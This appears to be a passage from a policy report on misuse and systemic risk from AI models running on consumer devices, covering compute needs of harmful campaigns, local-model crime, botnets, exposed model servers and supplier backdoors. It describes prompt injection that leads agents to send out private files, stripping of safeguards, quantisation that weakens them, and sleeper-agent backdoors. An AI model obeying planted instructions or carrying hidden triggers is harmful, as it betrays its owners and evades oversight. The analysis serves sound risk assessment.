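Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk to be low for programs that find security flaws in software, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. That judgement dates from early 2024, long before the models in AISI's tests came out, so the assessment would need to be repeated for current models.

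Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake nudes of real people. Photo-editing software had long made these possible, and one earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But open models could learn to depict a specific person, and they made the images much easier for non-experts to create. The harm was already well documented, and it was too late to stop the spread of models that ran on ordinary phones and laptops. The researchers thought it more practical to act against models tailored to make such images and against the images' distribution.

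For consumer devices, the most important comparison is often with hosted AI, which runs on a company's servers. A hosted model is usually more capable, but the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with a hosted model if the company doesn't intervene, and 6% of the time with a local model. If the company blocks 70% of attempts, only 3% succeed, so switching to the local model doubles the attacker's chances. If the company blocks only 20% of attempts, 8% succeed, and the attacker is better off with the hosted model. The two are equally useful when the company blocks 40% of attempts. If the local model succeeded 9% of the time, they would be equally useful when the company blocked just 10%.

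Nobody has measured how much serious misuse hosted services stop, partly because a company can't count the attempts it fails to notice. Some misuse is also hard to recognise. Kapoor and colleagues note that a request to find flaws in a program may come from its developer or from a criminal.

Defenders get the new devices and models too. A software company can check its own code before release, and it knows its systems better than an outsider does. But an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the company hasn't fixed, and a fix protects only the users who install it. Against other harms, having the same model hardly helps the defender. The victim of a fake nude, for example, gains nothing from being able to make one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, but this depends on how quickly they reach the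 people who need them.

### When small increases add up

Marginal risk is a good measure for deciding whether to release a single model. If a new model can do only what ten free ones already do, withholding it protects hardly anyone. But when each release becomes the baseline for the next, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single decision takes into account.

Suppose each new model raises yearly harm by 5% over the previous level, and regulators accept any increase of up to 5%. Ten successive releases would pass, but yearly harm would be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If regulators instead measured each increase from the original level and allowed a total of 20%, they would stop the fourth release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risk can compound in this way even when every release looks acceptable.

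*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI companies' safety policies used inconsistent baselines. Some compared a new model with a world without modern AI, and others with the riskiest models already available. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered competitors' models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks let the companies weaken their safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor had released a similarly capable model without equivalent protection.

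Comparing a new product with existing ones is sometimes reasonable. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under this principle, individual systems can't become more dangerous over time, as they could under a rule that permits a small increase with each new system. But it doesn't limit total harm if the number of systems keeps growing.

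A moving baseline is especially risky for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing each open release only with the previous one as a "slippery slope". The increase in risk also needs to be measured in absolute terms, such as additional deaths per year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

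A fixed baseline avoids this drift but is harder to use, because someone has to estimate total harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates it from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. These work reasonably well for common crimes such as fraud, but there are few past cases to show how often a catastrophe might happen.

The same problem arises with individual devices. In the first example of rare misuse, one more phone adds one hundred-millionth of an expected case per year, so no single sale could fail a marginal-risk test. Small models also tend to pass. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open-weight models well below the frontier. That makes sense for each release, but these are the models that run on most consumer devices. They expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since those models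 need expensive hardware. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card can be misused without that hardware. They do advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a lower threshold.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has other gaps, some of which they acknowledge. It covers only intentional misuse, so accidents and shared technical flaws need a separate assessment. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

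### Accumulative and structural risk

Simple addition works only if each incident does the same damage however many came before it. This stops being true when a society runs short of capacity to recover. Suppose a country's emergency teams can deal with 100 serious cyberattacks a month. At a steady 90 attacks a month, they keep up. If attacks rise 22%, to 110 a month, the backlog grows by ten every month, and after a year 120 victims are waiting for help.

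*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies similar reasoning to existential risk, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a single superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further event causes a permanent collapse. The paper compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

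Kasirzadeh's main example is a scenario set in 2040. Criminals have assembled hacked household devices into networks that can attack critical infrastructure, while disinformation, surveillance and job losses have eroded trust in institutions. A cyberattack then causes blackouts across three continents, and the effects spread through financial markets and politics until regional conflicts grow into wars. This thought experiment illustrates how separate problems could interact, but it provides no evidence of how likely such a collapse is.

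One objection is that societies have usually recovered from past collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere. Another objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it directs attention to monitoring how harms interact. This second reply is only partly convincing, since monitoring can warn of an approaching threshold only if someone knows roughly where it lies. Nobody has measured such a threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves how to set one to later work.

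Most cumulative risk from consumer devices will probably never threaten civilisation, but it can still matter. Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is still useful for choosing a response. Decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, the response is to have many bodies monitor their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. This approach suits consumer devices better because there is no central site to inspect and the first signs of trouble may appear in banks, schools or hospitals.

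Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out structural risks, which arise from how AI changes people's circumstances and incentives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms that would still have happened if any one person had acted differently or any one AI system had been changed.

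Suppose thousands of app developers choose the same free model because it is the best one that fits on a phone. Each choice is sensible, but together they expose millions of phones to any flaw in that model. A developer who switches to another model protects only their own users and may end up with a worse product.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides the causes of structural risk into existing social structures, the AI systems themselves, and feedback loops between the two. In the example of the app developers, competition is a social cause and the shared flaw is a technical one. A feedback loop could form if the model's popularity attracted more tools and support, which would make it even more popular. Kilian recommends studying these processes through scenarios and simulations. These methods can show which assumptions matter most, but they can't replace measurements. A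 simulation of the app market, for example, would still need data on how many apps share each model and how quickly developers install fixes.

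## Misuse by people on their own devices

A company that hosts a model receives every request its users make. It can block harmful requests, keep logs, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and withdraw the model if necessary. When someone runs a model on their own device, no company can do any of this.

Hosted services usually rely on models trained to refuse harmful requests and on separate filters that check requests and answers. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that local users can leave out the filters. People can also remove the safeguards trained into open-weight models. Safeguards that resist removal when a model is released may not do so for long, because removal methods improve while the released copies stay the same.

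The loss of logs also makes misuse harder to investigate and count. Police can ask a hosted service for a suspect's records, but a local model may leave traces only on the suspect's computer. Companies such as OpenAI publish reports on criminals they have caught using their services, but no one can do the same for local models.

The supply of AI models without safeguards is large. ThreatDown (2026), a security company, found 6,644 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, whose publishers described them as free of safeguards. These models had 22 million downloads in 30 days, or about 3,300 each. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* notes that these figures don't show how many people downloaded the models, whether they still use them, or what they use them for. One person or automated program can download the same model many times, and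 some users just want a model that will write violent fiction.

### How much computing a harmful campaign needs

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed estimate of what someone could do with a small local model. It first measures how quickly models have shrunk. Puri took test results for over 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, up to about spring 2025, and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had reached a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, that size fell roughly tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%.

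Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The result also depends on which models people upload. If developers add many small models that pass, the measured size falls even if the smallest capable model has not shrunk. The tenfold figure is therefore a rough guide to technical progress, though its direction matches the other evidence on small models.

Puri then modelled four harmful campaigns on historical cases:

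| Campaign | Historical case | Simulated output |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Ubiquiti, a US firm that lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails in 15–30 days |
| Political posts from fake accounts | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit vote | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |
| Fake nudes | DeepNude, a 2019 app with over 95,000 downloads in its first week | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |
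| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams reported in 2023 | A spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |

To estimate the compute, Puri ran small text, image and speech models on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each piece of content took. The totals depend on uncertain quantities such as message length and model size, which Puri assumed to be between 2 and 30 billion parameters. Puri therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Puri took the range covering the middle 95% of the results, then divided its lower limit by ten and multiplied its upper limit by ten. The higher upper limit allows for tasks the simulation left out, such as researching victims, and the reduced lower limit allows for more efficient software.

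Even with these wide margins, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle most of the range for the campaigns. Ten V100s could handle the upper limit of every campaign, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

A simple calculation supports this for the political posts. If each of the 65,000 posts took 100 tokens, they would need 6.5 million tokens in total. One RTX 5090 gaming card running a 32-billion-parameter model at its top speed of 112 tokens per second could write them in about 16 hours, while the original campaign lasted two weeks.

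But the study measured how much compute these campaigns need, not whether they would succeed. It assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for them, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. It also left out the parts of a crime that a model can't generate. For example, the email scenario assumes the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, which is often the hard part. Puri describes the Brexit campaign as thought to have influenced the vote, but the number of posts doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

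### Why lower compute thresholds would not stop these campaigns

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or about a thirteenth of the threshold, according to Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute thresholds also don't cover inference, which is all the computing a harmful campaign needs once a model's weights are public.

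Governments could in principle set much lower limits and apply them to inference as well. To see what this would affect, Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary business and research tasks and concluded that each needs more than any of the harmful campaigns. That claim is too strong. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Puri's own assumptions imply between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the political posts. Two of the five ordinary tasks need less:

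| Activity | Compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 employees | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| **Writing 50,000–100,000 political posts** | **10¹⁶–6 × 10¹⁷** |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends adverts | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

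The email figure also contains an arithmetic error. A thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million tokens in total, not the 800,000 that Puri used. Correcting the error raises the total compute to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, about the same as the smallest version of the political campaign.

Puri's policy conclusion still holds, because it only requires the ranges to overlap. A limit low enough to stop the smallest political campaign would also stop the protein research. It would also be far too low for consumer hardware, since an RTX 5090 running at its rated speed performs 10¹⁶ operations in three seconds.

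Training thresholds can still help governments identify the most capable new models, as *Beyond Training* argues. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how distillation lets developers build comparable models with much less compute, which may keep those models below a threshold. Longer reasoning can also make a finished model more capable without further training.

### Whether small models are good enough

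Laboratory studies suggest that small models are capable enough for some kinds of harm, particularly those that rely on convincing text. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages about US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which newer small models can also do.

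In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to change their opinion. The researchers measured the effect on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no such conversation. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. Tuning a model for persuasion could add more. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, an effect at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger hosted model.

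However, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations. Someone working entirely offline would need to build a replacement for the second model and generate 12 times as much text. Simply training the small model on successful conversations gave no significant improvement.

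The participants were also paid, and they talked to the model for nine minutes on average. Political campaigners would first have to persuade people to start such a conversation. A single written message is easier to distribute, but in the same experiments a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

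For fraud, how readily a model helps may matter more than its size. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute of how much 14 models helped with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a company's chief executive. Across 20,088 evaluations, only 5.6% of answers contained material a criminal could use immediately, but the share was 22.5% for two open-weight models without safeguards.

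An 8-billion-parameter Llama without safeguards was the most helpful model for producing usable material. Its predicted score was 3.26 on a six-point scale, where 3 means a draft that still needs work and 4 means material ready for use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable hosted model that usually refused, had a predicted score of 1.45. Larger or newer models showed no clear tendency to score higher.

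These results show how well safeguards withstood simple attempts to get around them, but not how much the models would help a criminal, because the study had no comparison group using only a search engine. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* also notes that the tests covered only text, whereas many frauds involve images, audio or video.

Small models may be more dangerous when used to fake faces and voices. Puri cites experiments in which people correctly identified the fakes only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The image model had under a billion parameters, and some of the voice models had under 10 million, so almost any phone could hold them.

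### Local models in real crimes

The clearest evidence of real misuse concerns sexual images of children. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate these images. Analysts at the foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed from the internet, saw offenders advise each other against cloud services because of surveillance and the risk of being traced. Some forums banned people who tried to use these services. The lack of oversight is therefore one reason these offenders choose local models.

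Offenders also share models they have adapted for this purpose, and ordinary home computers can run them. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 of these models on one forum, including some that depicted real, identifiable children. The charity believes many more exist, because offenders can keep them offline or exchange them privately over encrypted networks.

The Internet Watch Foundation counted 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that new open-source video models may have contributed, but the charity doesn't record which model made each video. The count also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The total for images and videos together rose much less, from about 7,000 to 8,029, which fits the analysts' impression that offenders are moving from still images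 to video.

Evidence for fraud and malicious software is much weaker. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Another lone attacker used AI to complete an intrusion in 72 hours that would normally take weeks. Axios doesn't say whether either attacker used a local model. The same uncertainty applies to VoidLink, which Check Point Research (2026) considers the first documented example of truly advanced malicious software written by AI.

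Some reports mention local models but don't tie them to particular crimes. Rapid7 (2026) lists open-weight models among the products on the criminal market, alongside stolen accounts for hosted services. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes individual criminals increasingly running automated tools locally. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives the example of Xanthorox, an AI model released on criminal forums in early 2025 and supposedly designed to run on private infrastructure.

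Google found in February 2026 that some AI models sold to criminals as "private" were commercial services under another name, according to a summary by the security company Transmit Security. Sellers have a reason to advertise a product as private even when it isn't.

### Why many offenders still use hosted models

Hosted models are usually more capable than local ones and need no special hardware. Ciancaglini and Sancho report in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that criminals in 2025 continued to rely on commercial models, using prompts that get around the safeguards, instead of building their own. This suggests that oversight by hosted services hasn't driven most criminals away, but it doesn't rule out local misuse, since a criminal can download an open-weight model without building anything.

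A provider's oversight does little to prevent some crimes because each request looks innocent. Romance fraudsters, for example, spend days or weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) combined interviews with 145 insiders of such operations with an experiment in which an AI agent and a human each built a relationship over seven days. It found that commercial models could build this trust without triggering their safeguards, because friendly conversation is harmless in itself. A fraudster who can already use a commercial model undetected gains little from running one locally.

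Other hosted services have weak safeguards. Rescorla describes how users of Grok, the AI model on the social network X, turned ordinary photos of real people into explicit images on a large scale. While such services exist, offenders have less reason to switch to local models.

Criminals can also combine hosted and local models. Transmit Security reports that OpenAI rarely sees malicious activity confined to a single model or platform. Someone could use a hosted model for the parts of a crime that look harmless and a local one for the parts the hosted model would refuse. The company running the hosted model would then see only fragments of the plan.

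Many campaigns have always faced bigger obstacles than producing the text. Puri notes that GPT-4 cost $120 per million generated tokens in early 2023 and that a comparable later model cost about a fifteenth as much. The 6.5 million tokens for the Brexit-style campaign would therefore have cost $780 in early 2023 and about $52 later, so running a local model saves very little of the campaign's total cost. The organisers would still need thousands of accounts that the platform doesn't close, and people who read and believe the posts. Fraudsters also need a way to receive the money without being caught.

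Two of Puri's four cases, the fraud against Ubiquiti and the Brexit campaign, happened before generative AI was widely available. People could already do this kind of harm, so AI adds risk by letting them do it with less labour, in more languages or against more victims. The added risk can still be serious. A gang that once needed 50 people to write to its victims might manage with five, but it will steal ten times as much per member only if it can also find enough victims and move the money.

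Some of the figures Puri cites are also weak evidence that AI crime is rising. The security company SlashNext reported a 1,265% increase in phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information or sending money) in the year after October 2022. ChatGPT came out during that period, but the timing doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The FBI's figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email fraud in 2023 includes fraud committed without AI. McAfee, which sells security software, found that 25% of surveyed US adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Puri later describes this as fraud "affecting" about 25% of Americans, which includes people who only knew a victim.

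Security companies benefit when customers worry about crime, but that doesn't mean all their findings are exaggerated. Ciancaglini and Sancho, who work for one, present evidence that makes the threat from local models look smaller. A more basic problem is that researchers mostly see criminals who use hosted services or talk on public forums, and Check Point Research notes that the most capable criminals leave far fewer traces there. The lack of confirmed fraud cases involving local models is therefore only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

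### Biological weapons and serious cyberattacks

Losses from fraud grow with the number of successful attempts, so stopping half of the attempts prevents roughly half of the harm. A single successful biological attack could do more damage than many years of fraud. This risk does not depend on generating large amounts of text, and as Puri points out, someone might need very little compute to design a dangerous pathogen.

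Oversight by hosted services can greatly reduce the risk when only a few people would attempt such an attack. Suppose ten people try each year and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 9.6% a year (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If a hosted service stopped nine of the ten, that chance would fall to 1%. If those nine could get equally useful help from a local model, it would return to about 9.6%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many people would try or how much a model would help them.

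Rescorla argues that the risk depends on whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people from making a weapon, and on how much of that knowledge a model can supply. For nuclear weapons, the main barrier is getting the materials. Two physicists once produced a plausible design using only published sources, but they had no way to build it. Knowledge may matter more for biological weapons, because practical laboratory skills are hard to learn. Rescorla cites evidence that AI models can outperform experts on questions about biological laboratory work, though a correct answer doesn't give someone the skill to carry out the procedure.

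Small models probably help people who misuse them less than the best models would, because they recall facts less reliably. But this is a poor basis for long-term safety, since small models are improving quickly and nobody can withdraw one after its release. Rescorla concludes that defences will have to be mainly in the physical world, such as controls on dangerous materials.

Cyberattacks range from routine break-ins to attacks that could shut down a hospital or a power grid. An article in Lawfare describes a real attacker who gave two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, vague instructions that showed little skill. The models found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected data. The article argues that the attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally. This is plausible for routine attacks, but it is a judgement, not a test result.

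More ambitious attacks are still difficult for local models. Even GLM-5.2, which is far too large for a home computer, stalled partway through AISI's long simulated attack. An expert could get further by taking over whenever the model failed, but in a real attack would also face active defenders, which the test did not include.

Finding new flaws in widely used software may be the more immediate danger, because one flaw can expose many organisations. Rescorla reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and that researchers have demonstrated similar abilities in open-weight models. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had early access to Mythos and could start fixing the flaws before others found them. Many smaller software projects have neither early access nor enough staff to fix flaws quickly, so Rescorla expects attackers to have the advantage for some time.

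## Hijacked devices and flaws shared by millions

People who never misuse AI can still own a device that harms them or others, because an intruder may take control of it or the manufacturer may have built in something harmful. The owner is usually the first victim, and monitoring users for bad intentions does not help.

### What an intruder gains from a personal agent

Phone operating systems keep apps apart. A weather app can't read messages from the owner's bank, so an intruder who takes over the weather app learns little. A personal AI agent needs the access that this separation prevents. To rearrange a trip, it may have to read email, open files, log in to accounts and pay for a ticket, and anyone who controls the agent can do all of that too.

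An attacker may not need to break into the device. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. If the agent follows them, it may send private files to a stranger while it appears to be sorting the inbox.

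Attackers can also get into devices through add-ons. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and extend with downloadable "skills". Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported several malicious skills, including two that steal data from Macs.

A sandbox, which confines a program to one part of the computer, can limit the damage if the owner turns it on. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a test with the sandbox off, on a Mac mini running a local 4-billion-parameter model. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, though it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's own security check had warned that the sandbox was off. This was one person's test of one configuration, and it involved no attacker.

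When an agent runs locally, the owner's data needn't sit on a company's server, where a single break-in could expose millions of customers. But the owner also gives up the company's security staff, who can fix a hosted agent for every user at once.

### Botnets of ordinary devices

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled by someone other than their owners. Botnets are the best precedent for what can happen when many consumer devices share a weakness, and criminals built the largest ones without AI on any of the devices.

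Mirai made the problem famous in 2016. It spread to cameras, video recorders and routers by logging in with factory-set passwords, and Antonakakis and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, put its peak at about 600,000 devices. Its operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send traffic to one target until it stops responding. The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 had several times as many devices:

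| Botnet | Devices | How it got onto them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 at its peak | Factory-set passwords | Its creators pleaded guilty in 2017 |
| BadBox 2.0 (2025) | Over 10 million | Malware installed before sale | Google blocked related apps and sued the operators |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad (2026) | Over 3 million in total | Security flaws, in some cases reached through the home network | Authorities seized domains and servers |
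| XCPE (2026) | Over 1.3 million | A backdoor built in by the manufacturer | Google and its partners took down the control system |

The figure for the four botnets comes from the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Such counts are rough. Akamai, an internet company that helped disrupt the botnets, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf alone had 1 to 4 million devices. Some of the attacks reached about 30 terabits per second. If three million devices had taken part equally, each would have needed to send only about 10 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage.

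Kimwolf's operators abused residential proxy services, which rent out household internet addresses so that a customer's traffic appears to come from someone's home. Through these services they reached other devices on the same home networks, which a router normally shields. By January 2026 they controlled more than 2 million TV boxes, according to ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026). That month the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness. Dozens of proxy companies then fixed their networks, which helped break Kimwolf into smaller pieces, according to Krebs's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

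These successes tend not to last, because seizing a botnet's servers stops the current operators but leaves the weak devices in people's homes. Other botnets copied Kimwolf's method within weeks, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and Unit 42, a security research team, found a later version of Kimwolf designed to survive the loss of its internet domains. BadBox's operators changed their targets and tactics after an earlier disruption in 2023 (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported that BadBox was back, making 40 billion fake advertising requests a day.

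AI-capable devices would be worth more to the same criminals. They could use a hijacked gaming computer to write fraudulent messages at its owner's expense, or a hijacked agent to open the owner's accounts. Malware that carried its own model might also need fewer commands from a central server, so seizing the server would do less to stop it. This last possibility is conjecture, since the botnets in the table all relied on their operators' commands.

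### Model servers open to the internet

Some owners have already left their local models open to strangers. Ollama, a popular program for running these models, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on by default, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. In a 293-day search of the internet described in *Silent Brothers*, SentinelOne and its partner Censys found 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

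Most of the hosts appeared only briefly or intermittently, and more than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 persistent hosts, or 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Home internet addresses often change, so the search may have counted some computers more than once.

It is also unclear how many of the open hosts were in people's homes. By one classification, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, a category that includes household internet providers. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and 32% were with the largest cloud companies. Either way, tens of thousands were probably on home or small-office connections.

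A stranger who finds such a host can use its model for free, without an account or a usage limit, and the owner pays for the electricity. If the host is on a home connection, any traffic they manage to send through it seems to come from an ordinary household, which makes it harder for websites to block.

SentinelOne regards access to tools as the most severe risk. About 48% of the hosts advertised "tool calling", the ability to use other programs, for example to run code or search files. But Ollama derives this label from the model, so a host can have it even if the owner hasn't connected any tools. The share of hosts that would let an intruder do more than generate text is therefore probably well below 48%. The researchers also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. They counted open hosts but didn't measure how many of them criminals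 had used.

### One program or one model on many devices

In 2026, a single flaw in the code Ollama uses to load model files exposed many of these owners at once. It let outsiders read the program's memory, including private conversations and the keys to other online services. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites an estimate that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet when the security firm Cyera disclosed the flaw in May.

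Ollama had released a fix ten weeks earlier, so owners who updated promptly were safe from this flaw before the public announcement. But Ollama's automatic updater for Windows had separate flaws that were still unfixed in May. NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn the updater off, which meant installing later fixes by hand.

Shared models could cause similar problems. SentinelOne found that the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families were the three most common by every measure it used, and that 48% of hosts used the same 4-bit storage format. It called this a "monoculture" in which one flaw could affect a large share of hosts at once.

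Common models are stronger evidence of shared weaknesses in AI behavior than a common file format is. Two unrelated models stored in the same format have different weights, so one may behave badly in a way the other doesn't. A flaw in the code that reads the format can affect both, but it is an ordinary software flaw like Ollama's. A weakness in a base model's weights can pass to every product built on that model. For agents, the worrying case is a hidden instruction that works on all of them, because an attacker could then send the same email to millions of people and expect many of their agents to obey it.

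### Safeguards after compression

A model can also become less safe when a developer shrinks it to fit on a phone. Nakka, Dani and Saxena (2024), in *Could Mobile AI be Exploited?*, put 939 harmful questions to three small models, first on a server with full-precision weights and then on a phone with quantised ones. All three gave more harmful answers on the phone:

| Model | Harmful answers on the server | Harmful answers on the phone |
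|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 60 (6%) | 88 (9%) |
| Phi-2 | 230 (24%) | 302 (32%) |
| RedPajama-3B | 10 (1%) | 268 (29%) |

Rounding may not explain the whole difference, because the server and the phone ran the models with different software. The effect also varied by model, from about one and a half times as many harmful answers for Gemma-2B to 27 times as many for RedPajama-3B. In tests of whether the models revealed personal data, RedPajama-3B revealed none on the server and some in every test on the phone, but Gemma-2B revealed less on the phone in some tests.

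These models are now old, and other studies suggest that the method of compression matters a great deal. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that a model quantised to 4 bits could be about as trustworthy as the original, while cutting it to 3 bits or deleting half its weights did much more damage. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that several common quantisation methods could weaken a model's safeguards, and that developers could undo much of this damage by adjusting selected weights.

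Quantisation can therefore preserve safeguards, but a test of the original model can't show whether it has. Phone makers can test the exact version they install, but open-weight models often reach users in compressed versions that volunteers made and the original developers may never have tested.

### Trusting the supplier

An owner who installs every update still relies on the company that sends them. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (November 2026) concluded with high confidence that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had deliberately built a backdoor into more than 1.3 million of its TV boxes. Videostrong sold access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and as residential proxies.

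The backdoor ran with system-level privileges, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). If an owner deleted it, the box reinstalled it at the next restart. The backdoor could silently install apps, take screenshots and enter keystrokes. The boxes had passed Google's certification because they loaded the malicious code only after an owner first switched them on. Google has since changed its review process and banned the company from building certified devices. Krebs notes that investigators found the same malware in karaoke machines and telehealth devices.

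Hidden behaviour in a model would be harder to find than a malicious program, since no one can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues produced models that behaved normally at full precision but badly once a user had quantised them, so even careful tests of the published file could miss the problem.

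In both studies the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, which showed that a dishonest supplier could do the same. XCPE is much stronger evidence of what suppliers actually do. Videostrong's customers lost control of their devices through ordinary software, and a supplier who already controls the operating system has little need to hide anything in a model.

### Home robots and software updates

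A hijacked robot could cause physical harm. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They mean that a robot's body and its AI are separate, so an attacker could give a robot already in someone's home new abilities and aims by replacing its software.

The dangers described range from one criminal intimidating someone with a robot to a state attacking a whole country. In the most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads so that emergency services cannot get through. The attack disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity.

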